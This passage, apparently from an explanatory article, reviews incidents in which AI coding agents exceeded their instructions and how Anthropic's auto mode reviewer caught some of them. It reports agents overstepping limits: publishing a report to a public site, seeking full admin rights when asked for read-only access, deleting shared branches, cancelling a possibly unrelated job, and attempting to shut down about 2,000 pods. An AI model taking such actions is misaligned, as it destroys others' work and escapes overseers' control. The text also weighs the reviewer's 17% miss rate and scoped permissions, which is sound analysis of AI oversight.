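| Tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an internal upload failed | Automated reviewer stopped it | A block on uploads to outside sites |
| Sought full administrative control when asked to set up read-only billing access | Automated reviewer stopped it | A limit on which permissions it can grant |

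Anthropic doesn't say whether a person had approved any of the first three actions, or which permission settings were in use. These actions are therefore better evidence of how agents exceed their instructions than of how checkpoints fail.

In an example based on the first case, the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent deleted the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to cancel the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Limiting the agent to the user's own branches and jobs would have protected colleagues, but the agent might still have chosen the wrong branch or job among them. An approval prompt that listed the exact branches or named the job would have helped the user catch that mistake, because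 they knew what they had meant.

The largest case was a near miss. During a long session, an agent tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of specialised chips that were running AI training jobs. Anthropic says that auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. This checkpoint was part of the software, so it did not depend on the agent remembering an instruction.

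Anthropic published this success in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had reason to choose a good example. At the 17% miss rate from Anthropic's March test, about one in six similar attempts would get through. If the agent's account could have stopped only the jobs the agent had started, everyone else's work would have been protected even when the reviewer made a mistake. Saved copies of the training runs would have let the teams restart and lose only the work done since the last copy.
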